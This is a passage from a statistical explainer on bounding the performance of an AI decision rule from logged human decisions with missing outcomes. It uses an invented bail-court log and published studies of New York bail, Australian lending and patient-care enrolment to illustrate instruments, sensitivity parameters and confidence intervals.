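The conclusion that the AI rule is better holds even if the caseloads are not equally risky, as long as the strict official's is no riskier than the lenient official's, because then at most 48 people in either would offend. This condition is plausible if the only steering comes from defence lawyers trying to get risky clients in front of the lenient official. If clerks send difficult cases to the strict official, that official's caseload is the riskier one and the useful upper bound is no longer available. An analyst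 would have to find out how the court assigns cases.

A monotone instrument doesn't have to involve officials. Prior arrests are a credible choice, assuming that people with prior arrests would offend at least as often, on average, as people without them if the court released everyone. This assumption doesn't require arrests to cause later offending.

Suppose 400 of the 700 low-risk defendants had no prior arrests. Officials released 380 of them, and 40 of those offended. Officials released 220 of the 300 with prior arrests, and 20 of those offended. At least 10% of the 400 would then offend if released. By assumption, at least 10% of the 300 would too, which is 30 people instead of the 20 in the log. This raises the lower bound on the AI rule's offence rate from 6% to 7% and leaves the upper bound at 16%.

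The improvement is small because officials detained more of the people with prior arrests. That group's upper bound was already higher than that of the people without arrests, so the assumption could not lower it. Manski and Pepper found the same when they studied how schooling affects wages, using scores on a US military aptitude test as a monotone instrument. They could plausibly assume that people with higher scores would earn at least as much on average with the same schooling. But the no-assumption bounds already rose with the score almost everywhere, so the assumption narrowed them only slightly.

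## Narrowing the bounds without an instrument

Many organisations have no usable instrument. A bank may send every application to one central team, and a small court may have only one judge. An analyst can still narrow the no-assumption bounds by assuming a limit on how much people with missing outcomes differ from similar people with recorded outcomes.

### Limiting the gap between seen and unseen risk

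Rambachan and colleagues build their framework on one quantity, which they call the confounding function:

δ(X) = P(Y(1) = 1 | D = 0, X) − P(Y(1) = 1 | D = 1, X)

In the pretrial example, this is the difference in risk between detained and released defendants with the same recorded characteristics. The log shows the released group's risk, μ₁(X), but not the detained group's. If we knew δ(X), we could work out the risk for everyone with those characteristics:

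P(Y(1) = 1 | X) = μ₁(X) + P(D = 0 | X) · δ(X)

The analyst chooses lower and upper limits for δ(X), which can vary with X, and these limits bound the AI rule's offence rate. In the invented log, officials detained one in seven of the low-risk group, and 10% of the low-risk defendants they released offended, so the whole group's risk is 10% + δ/7. The AI rule releases this group, which is 70% of all defendants, so the rule's offence rate is 7% + 0.1δ. This equals the officials' 10% if δ is 30 percentage points.

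Setting δ to zero for everyone is the same as assuming ignorability. Letting it range from −μ₁(X) to 1 − μ₁(X) gives the no-assumption bounds, because the detained group's risk can then be anything from 0 to 1.

A simple assumption between these extremes is that detained people are between 1/R and R times as likely to offend as released people with the same record. If R is 2, then of the 100 people whom only the rule would release, between 5 and 20 would have offended, and the rule's offence rate is between 6.5% and 8%. Lending researchers already use a cruder method, adjusting the default rate among accepted applicants to guess the rate among rejected ones.

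The ratio is a poor choice where the recorded risk is close to zero. If none of the released people in a group offended, any value of R implies that none of the detained people in that group would have either. Limiting the difference between the two risks in percentage points avoids this.

### Using a proxy outcome

Sometimes a related outcome, called a proxy outcome, is recorded for everyone. Researchers studying mortgages may be able to see whether rejected applicants defaulted on a credit card, and a hospital that didn't test a patient for a heart attack can look at the patient's later health. Rambachan and colleagues show how to bound δ by assuming that, among people with the same recorded characteristics, the proxy matches the true outcome equally often whether or not that outcome is in the log.

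Suppose the court knows whether police arrested each defendant in the two years after the case closed. For 90% of the released low-risk defendants, this record matches whether they offended before trial. Police later arrested 15 of the 100 low-risk defendants whom officials had detained. We assume the record is wrong about 10 of these 100 people, meaning that it doesn't match what they would have done before trial if released. If all 10 were would-be offenders whom police did not later arrest, 25 of the 100 would have offended. If all 10 were among the 15 later arrested, only 5 would have offended. The rule's offence rate is then between 6.5% and 8.5%.

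The assumption could easily fail here, because someone who loses a job while in detention may be more likely to offend later. Later arrests would then be a worse guide to how detained people would have behaved if released before trial.

An instrument also limits δ. The table expresses the strong instrument's earlier result in this form, alongside the other assumptions.

| Assumption | δ in the low-risk group (points) | Would-be offenders among the 100 | AI rule's offence rate |
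|---|---|---|---|
| No hidden factors | 0 | 10 | 7% |
| Half to twice the released group's risk | −5 to +10 | 5 to 20 | 6.5% to 8% |
| Proxy outcome | −5 to +15 | 5 to 25 | 6.5% to 8.5% |
| Strong instrument | +6 to +26 | 16 to 36 | 7.6% to 9.6% |
| None | −10 to +90 | 0 to 100 | 6% to 16% |

An analyst who accepts several assumptions can keep only the values that all of them allow. The proxy and the strong instrument together limit the number of would-be offenders to between 16 and 25, so the rule's offence rate is between 7.6% and 8.5%.

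### A credit score in Australia

Rambachan and colleagues applied the framework to 372,346 personal loan applications to Commonwealth Bank of Australia between July 2017 and July 2019. The median loan was AU$10,000. About a third of the applications led to a loan, and 2% of those loans defaulted within five months. The researchers assumed that unfunded applicants were between 1 and R times as likely to default as funded applicants with the same characteristics.

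They first built a credit score that predicts the highest default risk this assumption allows. With R at 2, the new score ranked many applicants differently from a score that ignores hidden factors. If a lender funded only the least risky third of applications, switching scores would change the decision on 10.1% of all applications. The rankings differ because the new score adds more risk for the kinds of applicant the bank seldom funded, whose outcomes are mostly missing.

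They then measured the mean square error of an ordinary score trained only on funded loans. This error is the average squared difference between the predicted probability of default and the outcome (1 for default, 0 otherwise). It was 0.143 with no hidden factors and between 0.138 and 0.182 with R at 2.

Assuming no hidden factors, the score's error was 0.169 for applicants with below-median incomes, about 24% higher than the 0.136 for those above the median. The bounds for the two groups do not overlap until R reaches 1.69, the breakdown value. For there to be no gap, some unfunded applicants must have been at least 1.69 times as likely to default as similar funded ones.

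Even that may not remove the gap. When the bounds first overlap, the gap disappears only if the higher-income group's error is as large as possible and the lower-income group's is as small as possible. Roughly, hidden factors would have to matter a lot among unfunded applicants with higher incomes and very little among those with lower incomes.

The result also depends on the measure. The area under the ROC curve is the chance that a score ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random non-defaulter. If there are no hidden factors, the score did about equally well on this measure for both groups (0.616 for lower incomes and 0.603 for higher incomes). With R at only 1.25, the two groups' ranges overlap almost completely.

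There are two reasons for caution. First, the reported errors are surprisingly large, given that a score that gave everyone a zero chance of default would have a mean square error of only 0.02 on the funded loans. The paper's account of the application doesn't explain the difference. Second, the assumption that unfunded applicants are never safer than funded ones is questionable, because some unfunded applicants turned the bank down. Rambachan and colleagues suggest that they may do so because they have an offer from a competitor, and people with better offers may well be safer borrowers.

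### Limiting how hidden factors changed the decision

Most work on hidden factors limits something else: how much they changed the odds of the past decision. The limit Λ that Olivas-Martinez and Tchetgen Tchetgen combined with an instrument comes from the marginal sensitivity model, which Zhiqiang Tan introduced in 2006. It restricts how far knowing the hidden factors can multiply or divide those odds:

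1/Λ ≤ [P(D = 1 | X, U) / P(D = 0 | X, U)] ÷ [P(D = 1 | X) / P(D = 0 | X)] ≤ Λ

Paul Rosenbaum's older model compares two people with the same recorded characteristics but different hidden factors, u and u′. Their odds can differ by a factor of at most Γ:

[P(D = 1 | X, u) / P(D = 0 | X, u)] ÷ [P(D = 1 | X, u′) / P(D = 0 | X, u′)] ≤ Γ

As with Λ, a Γ of 1 means that there are no hidden factors.

To see how these numbers relate to risk, suppose that 40 of the 100 low-risk people whom officials detained would have offended. The low-risk group then contains 100 would-be offenders. Officials released 60 of them and detained 40, so their odds of release were 1.5 to 1. The odds for the whole group were 6 to 1, four times as high, so Λ must be at least 4. Officials released 540 of the other 600 people and detained 60. Their odds were 9 to 1, six times the odds for would-be offenders, so Γ must be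 at least 6.

| Would-be offenders among the 100 | AI rule's offence rate | Risk compared with released people | Smallest Λ | Smallest Γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7% | Equal | 1 | 1 |
| 20 | 8% | 2 times | 2 | 2.25 |
| 40 | 10% | 4 times | 4 | 6 |
| 70 | 13% | 7 times | 7 | 21 |

The AI rule therefore stays better than the officials until the people they detained are four times as likely to offend as the people they released, 10% of whom offended. The breakdown value is 4 for Λ but 6 for Γ.

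Rambachan and colleagues use Bayes' rule to prove that a limit of Λ on the odds implies that the detained group's risk is between 1/Λ and Λ times the released group's. They use the same conversion for Γ, which is valid but overcautious, because here it would put Γ's breakdown value at 4 instead of 6. Guerdan and colleagues also use the conversion and acknowledge that it may not give the narrowest range for Rosenbaum's model.

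Rambachan and colleagues argue that limits on the odds are hard to judge when people made the decisions. To defend a value of Λ, an analyst has to know how much a judge's private impressions changed the odds of release. This is even harder in lending, where the applicant's choice matters as well as the bank's. It is easier to ask a loan officer how much riskier rejected applicants are than accepted ones with similar files.

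This is a good argument for bounding the risk in courts and banks, but the odds are sometimes easier to judge. If a clinic gives out a scarce device almost at random, its staff may know how far their choices depart from chance but have little idea how the patients who didn't get the device would have done with it.

### Choosing a sensitivity parameter

R, Λ and Γ are sensitivity parameters, and the log cannot determine their values. One way to find a reasonable value is to pretend that a recorded characteristic is hidden and see how much it would have mattered.

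In the earlier version of the invented log that records prior arrests, officials released 380 of the 400 low-risk defendants without prior arrests (odds of 19 to 1) and 220 of the 300 with prior arrests (odds of 2.75 to 1). The odds for the whole group are 6 to 1. If the log had omitted prior arrests, Λ would have to be at least 19/6, or about 3.2, which is uncomfortably close to the breakdown value of 4.

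But prior arrests were only weakly related to offending. Among released defendants, 10.5% of those without prior arrests offended, compared with 9.1% of those with them. Accounting for prior arrests lowers the estimated number of would-be offenders among the 100 from 10 to 9.4, which hardly affects the comparison with the officials. Λ limits only a hidden factor's effect on the decision, and the bounds assume the worst about its relationship to the outcome. An analyst who uses this method should therefore check how strongly a factor is related to both the decision and the outcome.

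An analyst can also use data from a similar court that assigns cases by lottery to estimate how much riskier detained people are than released people. In the invented log, the strong instrument implies that detained people are between 1.6 and 3.6 times as likely to offend. A neighbouring court with no lottery might reasonably use that range if its officials work similarly.

A third option is to consult experts, such as the doctors who made the decisions, as Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues (2020) recommend in *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding*.

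None of these methods can rule out hidden factors stronger than the chosen parameter value allows. For example, an official might hear a defendant threaten a witness, which is more alarming than anything in the file. Critics can therefore object that the value is arbitrary and that an analyst could choose whichever one gives the desired answer.

This objection is fair if the analyst reports only one value, but weaker if the analyst reports the breakdown value, because readers can then judge whether hidden factors could be that strong. Breakdown values can still be hard to interpret. Forty would-be offenders correspond to a breakdown value of 4 in one model and 6 in another, and quadrupling a 2% risk is very different from quadrupling a 20% risk. It is probably clearest to ask the court whether 40 or more of these 100 people would have offended.

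### Enrolling patients in a care programme

Guerdan and colleagues used the marginal sensitivity model to compare two ways of enrolling patients in a programme for people at high risk of illness. Doctors had made the original decisions with the help of an algorithmic risk score. The alternative was an algorithm that predicted each patient's medical costs and enrolled everyone whose predicted costs were above a threshold.

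The data were about 48,000 synthetic records that preserve the averages and correlations of real patient data. Doctors had enrolled only about 1% of the patients, so nearly all the outcomes of enrolment were missing, and the bounds would have been uninformative without strong assumptions. The researchers therefore built a smaller sample from all 452 enrolled patients and 2,000 randomly chosen others, which raised the enrolment rate to 18%.

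With the sensitivity parameter at 1.2, the algorithm alone did worse than the doctors with their risk score. A smaller share of the patients it would leave out could safely be left out. This held for every subgroup examined except White patients under 65. The algorithm also had a higher expected loss if missing a sick patient is ten times as bad as enrolling a healthy one.

A limit of 1.2 is a strong assumption. It means that patients whom doctors left out differed in risk by at most about 20% from enrolled patients with the same records, even though the doctors had met the patients and enrolled very few of them. The sampling also changed the population, raising the share of patients enrolled from 1% in the real programme to 18%. Guerdan and colleagues present the exercise as an illustration, not a verdict on either policy.

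Their simulations show more clearly the benefit of cancelling the uncertainty that two policies share. In one comparison of true positive rates, the breakdown value rose from 1.4 when they bounded each policy separately to 2.3 when they bounded the difference directly.

### Sharp bounds for outcomes on a scale

Converting Λ into a limit on risk works for yes-or-no outcomes. *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning Under Unobserved Confounding* (Hess, Frauen and colleagues, 2025) uses a sharp formula that also covers outcomes on a scale, such as days in hospital, and more than two possible decisions.

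Suppose shorter stays are better and Λ is 4. The worst case for patients who did not receive a treatment comes from reweighting the outcomes of similar patients who did. The longest fifth of stays each get a weight of 4, and the rest each get 0.25. These weights average to 1, because 4 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 1. In general, the cut-off is at the Λ/(1 + Λ) quantile. The bound is sharp because any worse reweighting would break the limit on the odds.

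Hess and colleagues also derive an efficient estimator, one with the lowest possible variance among unbiased estimators, and use it to find the policy with the best worst-case value. An earlier method by Nathan Kallus and Angela Zhou has the same aim, but its bounds are not sharp and its calculation can be unstable.

In simulations with weak hidden factors (Λ = 2), standard methods that ignore these factors found policies that improved on random treatment by about 1.3 units, compared with 1.1 for the new method. When the hidden factors were stronger (Λ = 6), the new method's policies improved on it by 0.89 units, Kallus and Zhou's by 0.40, and the better standard method's by 0.18.

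Hess and colleagues also used data from the International Stroke Trial, which randomly assigned patients to aspirin, heparin, both or neither. To create a hidden factor, they removed many patients from the training data based on their treatment and blood pressure, then deleted the blood pressure column. Their method found the policy with the longest survival and performed best with the sensitivity parameter at 24. They could tell which value was best only because the trial had randomised treatment, so an organisation with only its own log could not tune the parameter this way.

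The bound on the new policy's improvement over the existing one is wider than it needs to be, because it doesn't cancel the uncertainty that the two policies share. A policy compared with itself could therefore appear to do harm.

### When decisions repeat

So far, each case has involved one decision. A hospital may make five decisions about the same patient, and the outcome can depend on all of them. Suppose a new rule agrees with the staff on each decision 90% of the time, regardless of what happened at the others. The staff's decisions then match the rule on all five for only 0.9⁵, or 59%, of patients. We don't know what would have happened to the other 41% under the rule, so the no-assumption range for a yes-or-no outcome is 41 percentage points wide. With ten decisions, it would be 65 points wide.

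Even weak hidden factors can cause large errors when they affect every decision. In an example from Namkoong and colleagues, half the patients will do well and half badly, whatever the treatment. Staff can partly tell which patients will do well and are more likely to treat them. If Rosenbaum's Γ is 2 at each step, 59% of patients treated once do well, and 85% of those treated five times in a row do. An analyst who assumed no hidden factors would conclude that 85% of patients do well if always treated and 15% if never treated, when the true figure is 50% in both cases.

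To keep the bounds useful, Namkoong and colleagues assume that hidden factors directly affect only one decision, at a known step. For example, when a patient arrives at hospital with sepsis, an undiagnosed heart condition may delay the sepsis diagnosis and therefore the first antibiotics. They assume that staff then follow standard protocols based on recorded measurements. Similarly, a bank employee might screen new clients for fraud, and all later decisions would depend on logged data.

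The analyst then applies Rosenbaum's limit to that one decision and adjusts for the recorded information at all the others. This also makes the calculation manageable, because hidden factors at several steps would make the unknown adjustments multiply together, and the researchers had no practical way to find the worst case.

They tested the method on a simulation of sepsis treatment with five decisions, where giving antibiotics at the start was better than withholding them. The true Γ was 5. Their bounds showed that antibiotics were better for any assumed Γ up to 5.6, whereas a simpler method's bounds showed this only up to 1.75.

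In a second simulation, therapists treated children with autism who spoke very little. Using a communication device from the start was better, but standard methods favoured starting with language therapy and adding the device later for children who responded slowly. The standard methods were wrong because the simulated therapists tended to give the scarce devices to children they thought would benefit. With Γ at 2, the new bounds showed that the apparent advantage of starting with therapy could be due entirely to those choices.

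The assumption that hidden factors affect only one decision is doubtful in intensive care, where staff keep noticing things about a patient that they don't write down. The method is still useful for ruling out weak evidence. If a small Γ at one step is enough to overturn a conclusion, hidden factors of the same strength at every step are enough too. But a conclusion that holds when hidden factors affect one step may not hold when they affect every step.

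David Bruns-Smith and Angela Zhou later allowed hidden factors to affect every decision, but required the factors at each step to be unrelated to those at earlier steps. According to Hess and colleagues, the resulting bounds are not sharp when there are more than two possible decisions. The assumption might hold for a lender whose staff deal with a new and unrelated problem each month, but it would not hold for a patient with an undiagnosed heart condition, which could influence every decision until someone finds it.

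## Estimating the bounds from a finite sample

A real log is a sample, so the estimates of both ends of the range vary by chance. With the strong instrument, a larger log would estimate the two ends (7.6% and 9.6%) more precisely, but the identified set would stay two percentage points wide.

### How many cases the verdict needs

The AI rule looks better than the officials because the upper end, 9.6%, is below their 10%. That end comes from the lenient official's 350 low-risk cases. In 48 of them, the official either detained the defendant (10) or released someone who offended (38). The share is 13.7%, and its standard error is:

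√(0.137 × 0.863 / 350) = 1.84 percentage points

The low-risk group is 70% of all defendants, so the standard error of the 9.6% is 0.7 × 1.84, or 1.29 points. This is about three times the 0.4-point gap between the rule and the officials.

Suppose the court wants a 90% chance of getting a 95% confidence interval that lies entirely below 10%. The gap then has to be at least 3.24 standard errors: 1.96 for the interval itself, and 1.28 in case the estimate happens to come out high. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of cases, so the log has to grow by a factor of:

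(3.24 × 1.29 / 0.4)² ≈ 109

That is about 38,000 low-risk defendants for the lenient official alone. The table shows how slowly the interval narrows if each estimate equals its true value.

| Defendants in the log | Identified set | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 7.6% to 9.6% | 5.3% to 12.1% |
| 10,000 | 7.6% to 9.6% | 6.9% to 10.4% |
| 100,000 | 7.6% to 9.6% | 7.4% to 9.9% |
| Unlimited | 7.6% to 9.6% | 7.6% to 9.6% |

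The officials' 10% is also an estimate. It is calculated from some of the same offences as the upper end, so the errors in the two figures partly cancel, and the standard error of their difference is about 1.1 points. With that standard error, the log would have to be about 80 times as large, rather than 109 times.

Few courts have this much data on one official. The New York bail data in *Evaluating Counterfactual Policies Using Instruments* cover nearly 600,000 cases, but the average judge handled fewer than 4,000. A larger gap would help much more than slightly more data. If the upper end were 8%, about 4,000 defendants would be enough, four times the original number.

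### Why the estimated range is too narrow

In a sample, some officials' estimates are too high and others too low by chance. Intersection bounds use the highest lower bound and the lowest upper bound across officials, which tends to select estimates whose errors narrow the range.

Suppose several officials are exactly as lenient as the one above, and each has 350 low-risk cases. The true range for each official is 7.6% to 9.6%. The table shows the average result of intersecting their estimated ranges.

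| Equally lenient officials | Highest lower end | Lowest upper end |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.6% | 9.6% |
| 2 | 8.3% | 8.9% |
| 5 | 9.0% | 8.1% |
| 20 | 9.8% | 7.2% |

With five officials, the estimated lower bound is already above the estimated upper bound on average, so no offence rate seems possible even though every assumption is true. An analyst who finds that the intervals don't overlap should therefore check whether chance could explain the result before concluding that the instrument is invalid.

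Manski and Pepper prove that the bias always has this direction. If L̂(z) is the estimated lower end from official z and L(z) is the true one, Jensen's inequality gives

E[max over z of L̂(z)] ≥ max over z of L(z)

and the reverse holds for upper ends. They also simulated an outcome between −1.96 and 1.96 whose true lower bound was −0.31. With 100 cases and eight values of the instrument, the average estimate was too high by between 0.31 and 0.53. With 1,000 cases and four values, it was too high by at most 0.02.

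### Correcting the bias

Chernozhukov, Lee and Rosen (2009), in *Intersection Bounds*, add a margin to each estimate before choosing the lowest:

upper limit = min over z of [Û(z) + k · s(z)]

Here Û(z) is the estimated upper end from official z, s(z) is its standard error and k is a critical value. An official with few cases has a large standard error, so an estimate that is too low by chance is less likely to set the upper limit. For the lower limit, the analyst subtracts k standard errors from each official's estimated lower end and takes the highest result.

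To find k, the analyst simulates the estimation errors for all officials many times, divides each error by its standard error and records the largest each time. Setting k to the 95th percentile of these largest errors gives a 95% confidence limit. Setting k to their median gives a corrected estimate that is "half-median unbiased", meaning that in large samples it falls below the true upper end at most half the time. In general, no method can remove the bias entirely.

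When calculating k, Chernozhukov and colleagues also leave out officials who clearly don't determine the limit. In the strong-instrument example, the strict official's upper end is so high that only the lenient official remains in the calculation. So k is 1.645, and the 95% limit on the rule's offence rate is 9.6 + 1.645 × 1.29, or 11.7%.

With 20 equally lenient officials, k is 1.82 for the estimate and 2.80 for the limit. The correction raises the average estimate from 7.2% to about 9.5%, and the average limit is 10.8%. Treating the 20 as a single official with 7,000 cases would give a tighter limit of about 10.1%. Random assignment justifies this, but the analyst should group officials by their release rates in earlier records, because grouping them by the offences in the log being analysed would bring back the selection problem.

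The ordinary bootstrap, which resamples the log and repeats the calculation, is not generally reliable for the highest or lowest of several estimates.

Another approach starts with a simultaneous confidence band, a set of intervals that all contain their true values at once with 95% probability. In the next step, called projection, the analyst finds the highest and lowest policy values consistent with any probabilities inside the band. Projection works for any bounds that come from a linear program, even with many officials, but its results are conservative. With 20 officials and two ends each, every interval needs a margin of about three standard errors.

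*Evaluating Counterfactual Policies Using Instruments* uses projection for the New York data. Its estimated ranges were empty until the researchers grouped together judges who had fewer than 300 cases. The confidence intervals were almost the same with or without this grouping, so they are a better basis for a decision than the estimated ranges.

A third remedy is smoothing, which replaces the maximum or minimum with a function that has no sharp corners. It is useful when the analyst chooses the best official separately for each kind of defendant and then averages over thousands of kinds. Levis and colleagues use the log-sum-exp function, which for a minimum is

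−(1/t) · log Σ exp(−t · U(z))

where a larger t means less smoothing. If two officials both have an upper end of 9.6% and t is 100, this gives 8.9%, an error larger than the gap between the rule and the officials. The analyst can widen the interval by the largest possible error, but that may make it uninformative.

Whitehouse, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Inference on Optimal Policy Values and Other Irregular Functionals via Softmax Smoothing*, smooth with a weighted average that gives most weight to the best value. When officials tie, the average equals the tied value. In simulated datasets of 5,000 cases, with about the right amount of smoothing, their 95% intervals for the value of the best possible policy contained the true value 92% to 94% of the time. Too much smoothing could make the intervals less reliable, so they recommend erring toward too little.

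### An interval for the true value or for the whole range

A 95% confidence interval for a range can be designed to contain either the rule's true offence rate or the entire identified set with 95% probability. An interval that covers the entire set also covers the true rate, but it is wider.

The ends of the no-assumption range, 6% and 16%, have standard errors of 0.75 and 1.16 points. A simple method covers both ends at once by adding 1.96 standard errors on each side, which gives 4.5% to 18.3%. But the true rate can't be near both ends of such a wide range. If it is 16%, an interval can realistically miss it only by stopping too low. A margin of 1.645 standard errors is therefore enough to cover the true rate, which gives an interval of 4.8% to 17.9%.

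*Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) explains that this shortcut fails when the identified set is very narrow, as Guido Imbens and Charles Manski pointed out in 2004. The interval can miss the true rate on either side, so a margin of 1.645 standard errors gives only about 90% coverage. Imbens and Manski's margin rises smoothly from 1.645 for a wide set to 1.96 for a single point. In 2009, Jörg Stoye clarified when their method is valid and proposed a version that first tests whether the two ends are close together.

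*Counterfactual Evaluation of Peer-Review Assignment Policies* (2023) uses Imbens and Manski's intervals for a problem much like the court's, estimating from logged data how a new way of assigning reviewers to papers would perform. But the method needs well-behaved estimates of both bounds, and *A Simple, Short, but Never-Empty Confidence Interval for Partially Identified Parameters* (2020) warns that intersection bounds are unlikely to provide them, so the analyst should correct the intersection bias before using these intervals.

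Mixing up the two kinds of interval can overstate what the data show. In simulations in *Monte Carlo Confidence Sets for Identified Sets* (2016), 90% intervals from a method that treats the answer as a single number contained the whole identified set only about 66% of the time.

A court that only wants to know whether the rule's offence rate is below 10% can avoid the choice by using a one-sided limit. The strong instrument gives a limit of 11.7%. Limits calculated this way are above the upper end of the set 95% of the time, so they are above the true rate at least as often.

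### Using prediction models without trusting them too much

Simple counts work when there are only a few kinds of defendant. If officials' caseloads are comparable only within the same courthouse and shift, and the analyst also wants to use age, charge and prior arrests, most groups will contain very few people. Prediction models can provide estimates for these small groups, but their errors carry over into the bounds.

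Debiased machine learning reduces this problem. Consider the upper end from one official z. Let W be 1 if the official detained the defendant or the defendant offended after release, and 0 otherwise. The estimator needs two models, which statisticians call nuisance functions because nobody is interested in them for their own sake:

- u(X) is the probability that W is 1 for a defendant with characteristics X who goes to official z.
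- λ(X) is the probability that such a defendant goes to official z.

A simple estimate averages the predicted û(X) over all the defendants whom the AI rule would release. The debiased estimate adds a correction to each prediction:

π(X) · { û(X) + [1{Z = z} / λ̂(X)] · [W − û(X)] }

The correction applies only to defendants who went to official z. It compares their recorded W with the prediction and gives more weight to kinds of defendant this official seldom sees. The upper end is the average of the whole expression over every case in the log, with zeros for defendants the rule would detain. For the lower end, W is 1 only if the defendant offended after release.

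For defendants with given characteristics, the average error that remains is:

[û(X) − u(X)] · [λ̂(X) − λ(X)] / λ̂(X)

The corrected estimate's error depends on the product of the two models' errors. Suppose the first model predicts 15.7% when the truth is 13.7%, and the second predicts a 55% chance of getting this official when the truth is 50%. The simple estimate is wrong by two points, but the corrected one is wrong by 0.02 × 0.05/0.55, or about 0.2 points. If the court assigns officials by a lottery with known odds, the second error is zero, and so is the product.

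This is why the method can use flexible models that learn slowly. With 10,000 cases, two models that are each off by less than 0.1 leave a combined error of about 0.01, roughly the size of the sampling error.

The prediction for each case must come from models trained without that case. A flexible model partly memorises the outcomes it was trained on, so W − û(X) would be too small and the correction would miss most of the error. Cross-fitting avoids this by dividing the log into, say, five parts. The analyst trains the models on four parts, applies them to the fifth, and repeats this until each part has been left out once. The standard error is the standard deviation of all the corrected values divided by the square root of the number of cases.

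When the analyst also chooses the best official for each kind of defendant, the models may pick the wrong one. Levis and colleagues show that these errors have little effect if near-ties between officials' bounds are rare. A wrong choice is likely only when two bounds are close, and then it changes the estimate only slightly. Smoothing is safer if exact ties are common.

Rambachan and colleagues and Hess and colleagues use similar corrections for bounds that limit the strength of hidden factors instead of using an instrument.

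*IV-ICL* replaces this work with a transformer trained on synthetic datasets. Given a new dataset, the transformer returns a probability distribution for the average effect, whose outer quantiles serve as bounds. In its tests, the intervals were narrower and more reliably valid than those from several standard methods, and it ran 20 to 500 times faster. It currently handles only instruments with two values, so it would not suit a court with many judges. A more fundamental problem is that the synthetic training data determine the shape of the distribution within the identified set, however large the real log is. The reported interval could therefore miss a possible effect that was rare in training.

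### When an official rarely sees some kinds of case

The correction divides by λ̂(X), so it is unstable if an official rarely handles a certain kind of case. If the lenient official hears only 2% of night-shift cases, each case in that 2% gets a weight of 50. The standard error for the night shift is then about five times what it would be if that official heard half of the night-shift cases.

Analysts often cap large weights, but this can introduce a bias that the confidence interval doesn't reflect. If an official's night cases have such weights, it is safer to ignore those cases and use the bounds from other officials for that shift. Leaving out an official can widen the true range but never makes it invalid.

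Rambachan and colleagues' method estimates detained people's risk from that of similar released people, so it requires officials to have released some defendants of every kind, which the instrument's bounds still don't require.

### Keeping the rule's training cases out

All these confidence intervals assume that the AI rule was fixed before the analyst looked at the data. If developers trained it on the same log, it will look better than it is.

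Suppose 1,000 released defendants fall into 100 kinds of ten people each, and the true offence rate is 10% for every kind. By chance, some kinds will have no recorded offences and others will have several. If a rule releases only the 50 kinds with the fewest offences, the offence rate among the people it releases would be about 3% in this sample but 10% among new defendants.

The analyst needs to estimate the bounds on cases that nobody used to train the rule, set its threshold or choose it over other rules. Cross-fitting doesn't ensure this, because it only separates the nuisance models from the cases they predict. If the rule uses a language model, the cases also need to be ones that nobody used to adjust the prompt. Cases decided after the model's training data end are the safest choice, since the training data may include news reports or published judgments about earlier ones.

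### A procedure to follow

1. Fix the AI rule, the outcome and the current practice to compare it with. Set aside cases that played no part in developing or choosing the rule, and use only these from now on.
2. Run the rule on these cases and count the disagreement cases. Calculate the no-assumption bounds, with Imbens and Manski's interval for the true value.
3. Find out how the court assigned cases. Record the courthouse, the shift and anything else that affected assignment, then compare officials' release rates and caseloads within those groups.
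4. Combine officials who have few cases, using release rates from earlier records. Leave an official out for any kind of case that the official rarely handles.
5. Calculate each official's lower and upper ends. Use simple shares if there are only a few kinds of case, and otherwise use the debiased estimator with cross-fitting.
6. To compare the rule with current practice, subtract each case's recorded outcome from its corrected value before averaging. The shared errors then cancel, and the standard error applies to the difference.
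7. Combine the officials' results using Chernozhukov and colleagues' correction or a simultaneous confidence band. Use smoothing if the best official varies across many kinds of case.
8. Report the corrected range and its confidence interval, and state whether the interval covers the true value or the whole set. If the estimated range is empty, test whether chance could explain it.
9. If the estimated range favours one side but the confidence interval includes a tie, calculate how many more cases would settle the question. If the estimated range itself includes a tie, look for a stronger instrument or a credible extra assumption, because more cases of the same kind are unlikely to help.
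10. Repeat the calculation while allowing the officials' caseloads to differ slightly, and report the difference at which the conclusion changes.

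## Evidence from courts and hospitals

Much of the evidence from real records comes from New York City's bail courts between 2008 and 2013. Judges there differ in leniency, and cases in the same court at the same time are assigned to them largely at random. Several research teams have studied these courts under different assumptions, so we can see how much each conclusion depends on its assumptions.

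### Comparing a model with New York's judges

In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) trained a series of decision trees, each correcting the errors of the trees before it, to predict which defendants would fail to appear in court. They then simulated releasing people in order of predicted risk. In the simulation, this reduced crime (mostly missed court dates) by up to 24.7% with the same share of defendants in jail, or reduced the number of people jailed by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime.

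Scoring judges on one outcome is fair only if they were trying to prevent it. Bail decisions in New York come close to meeting this condition. Rambachan and Ludwig (2024), in *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, describe the judges' task as predicting whether defendants would fail to appear if released. Judges may still have cared about other things, such as whether detention would make someone lose a job. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, a review of research on AI and judges, report that the simulated gains remained when the researchers allowed for judges giving weight to employment and marital status.

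The simulated rule would release some defendants whom judges had detained. Many of them resembled defendants whom lenient judges had released, but those whom even the most lenient judges detained had no comparison group. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore repeated the simulation under different assumptions about how much hidden factors had influenced those detentions.

The invented log illustrates such an exercise. The lenient official detained 10 of 350 low-risk defendants with the strong instrument and 40 with the weak one. The table gives the AI rule's offence rate under different assumptions about these detained defendants.

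| Assumed risk of those the lenient official detained | Strong instrument | Weak instrument |
|---|---|---|
| Same as those the official released | 7.8% | 7.5% |
| Twice as high | 8.0% | 8.3% |
| Three times as high | 8.3% | 9.2% |
| Certain to offend | 9.6% | 14.6% |

The last row is the upper end of the lenient official's interval, so the most pessimistic assumption gives the same answer as the bounds. With the strong instrument, the rule does better than the officials' 10% whatever we assume, but with the weak one it does so only if the 40 people are less than about four times as risky as those released. Both New York figures are similarly qualified by "up to" because harsher assumptions about the people whom every judge detained would make the gains smaller.

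The comparison between judges also showed that strict judges jailed extra people from across the whole range of predicted risk. If they had only set a lower limit on acceptable risk, the extra people would have been the riskiest of those whom lenient judges released. Strict judges could have been acting on information that the model lacked. But Kleinberg and colleagues also trained another model to imitate the judges' decisions, and it did better at reducing crime than the judges did. This suggests that when judges departed from their usual pattern, they were more often inconsistent than perceptive. They also gave too much weight to the current charge, tending to release high-risk people accused of something minor and to treat low-risk people accused of something serious as dangerous.

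### If judges released everyone

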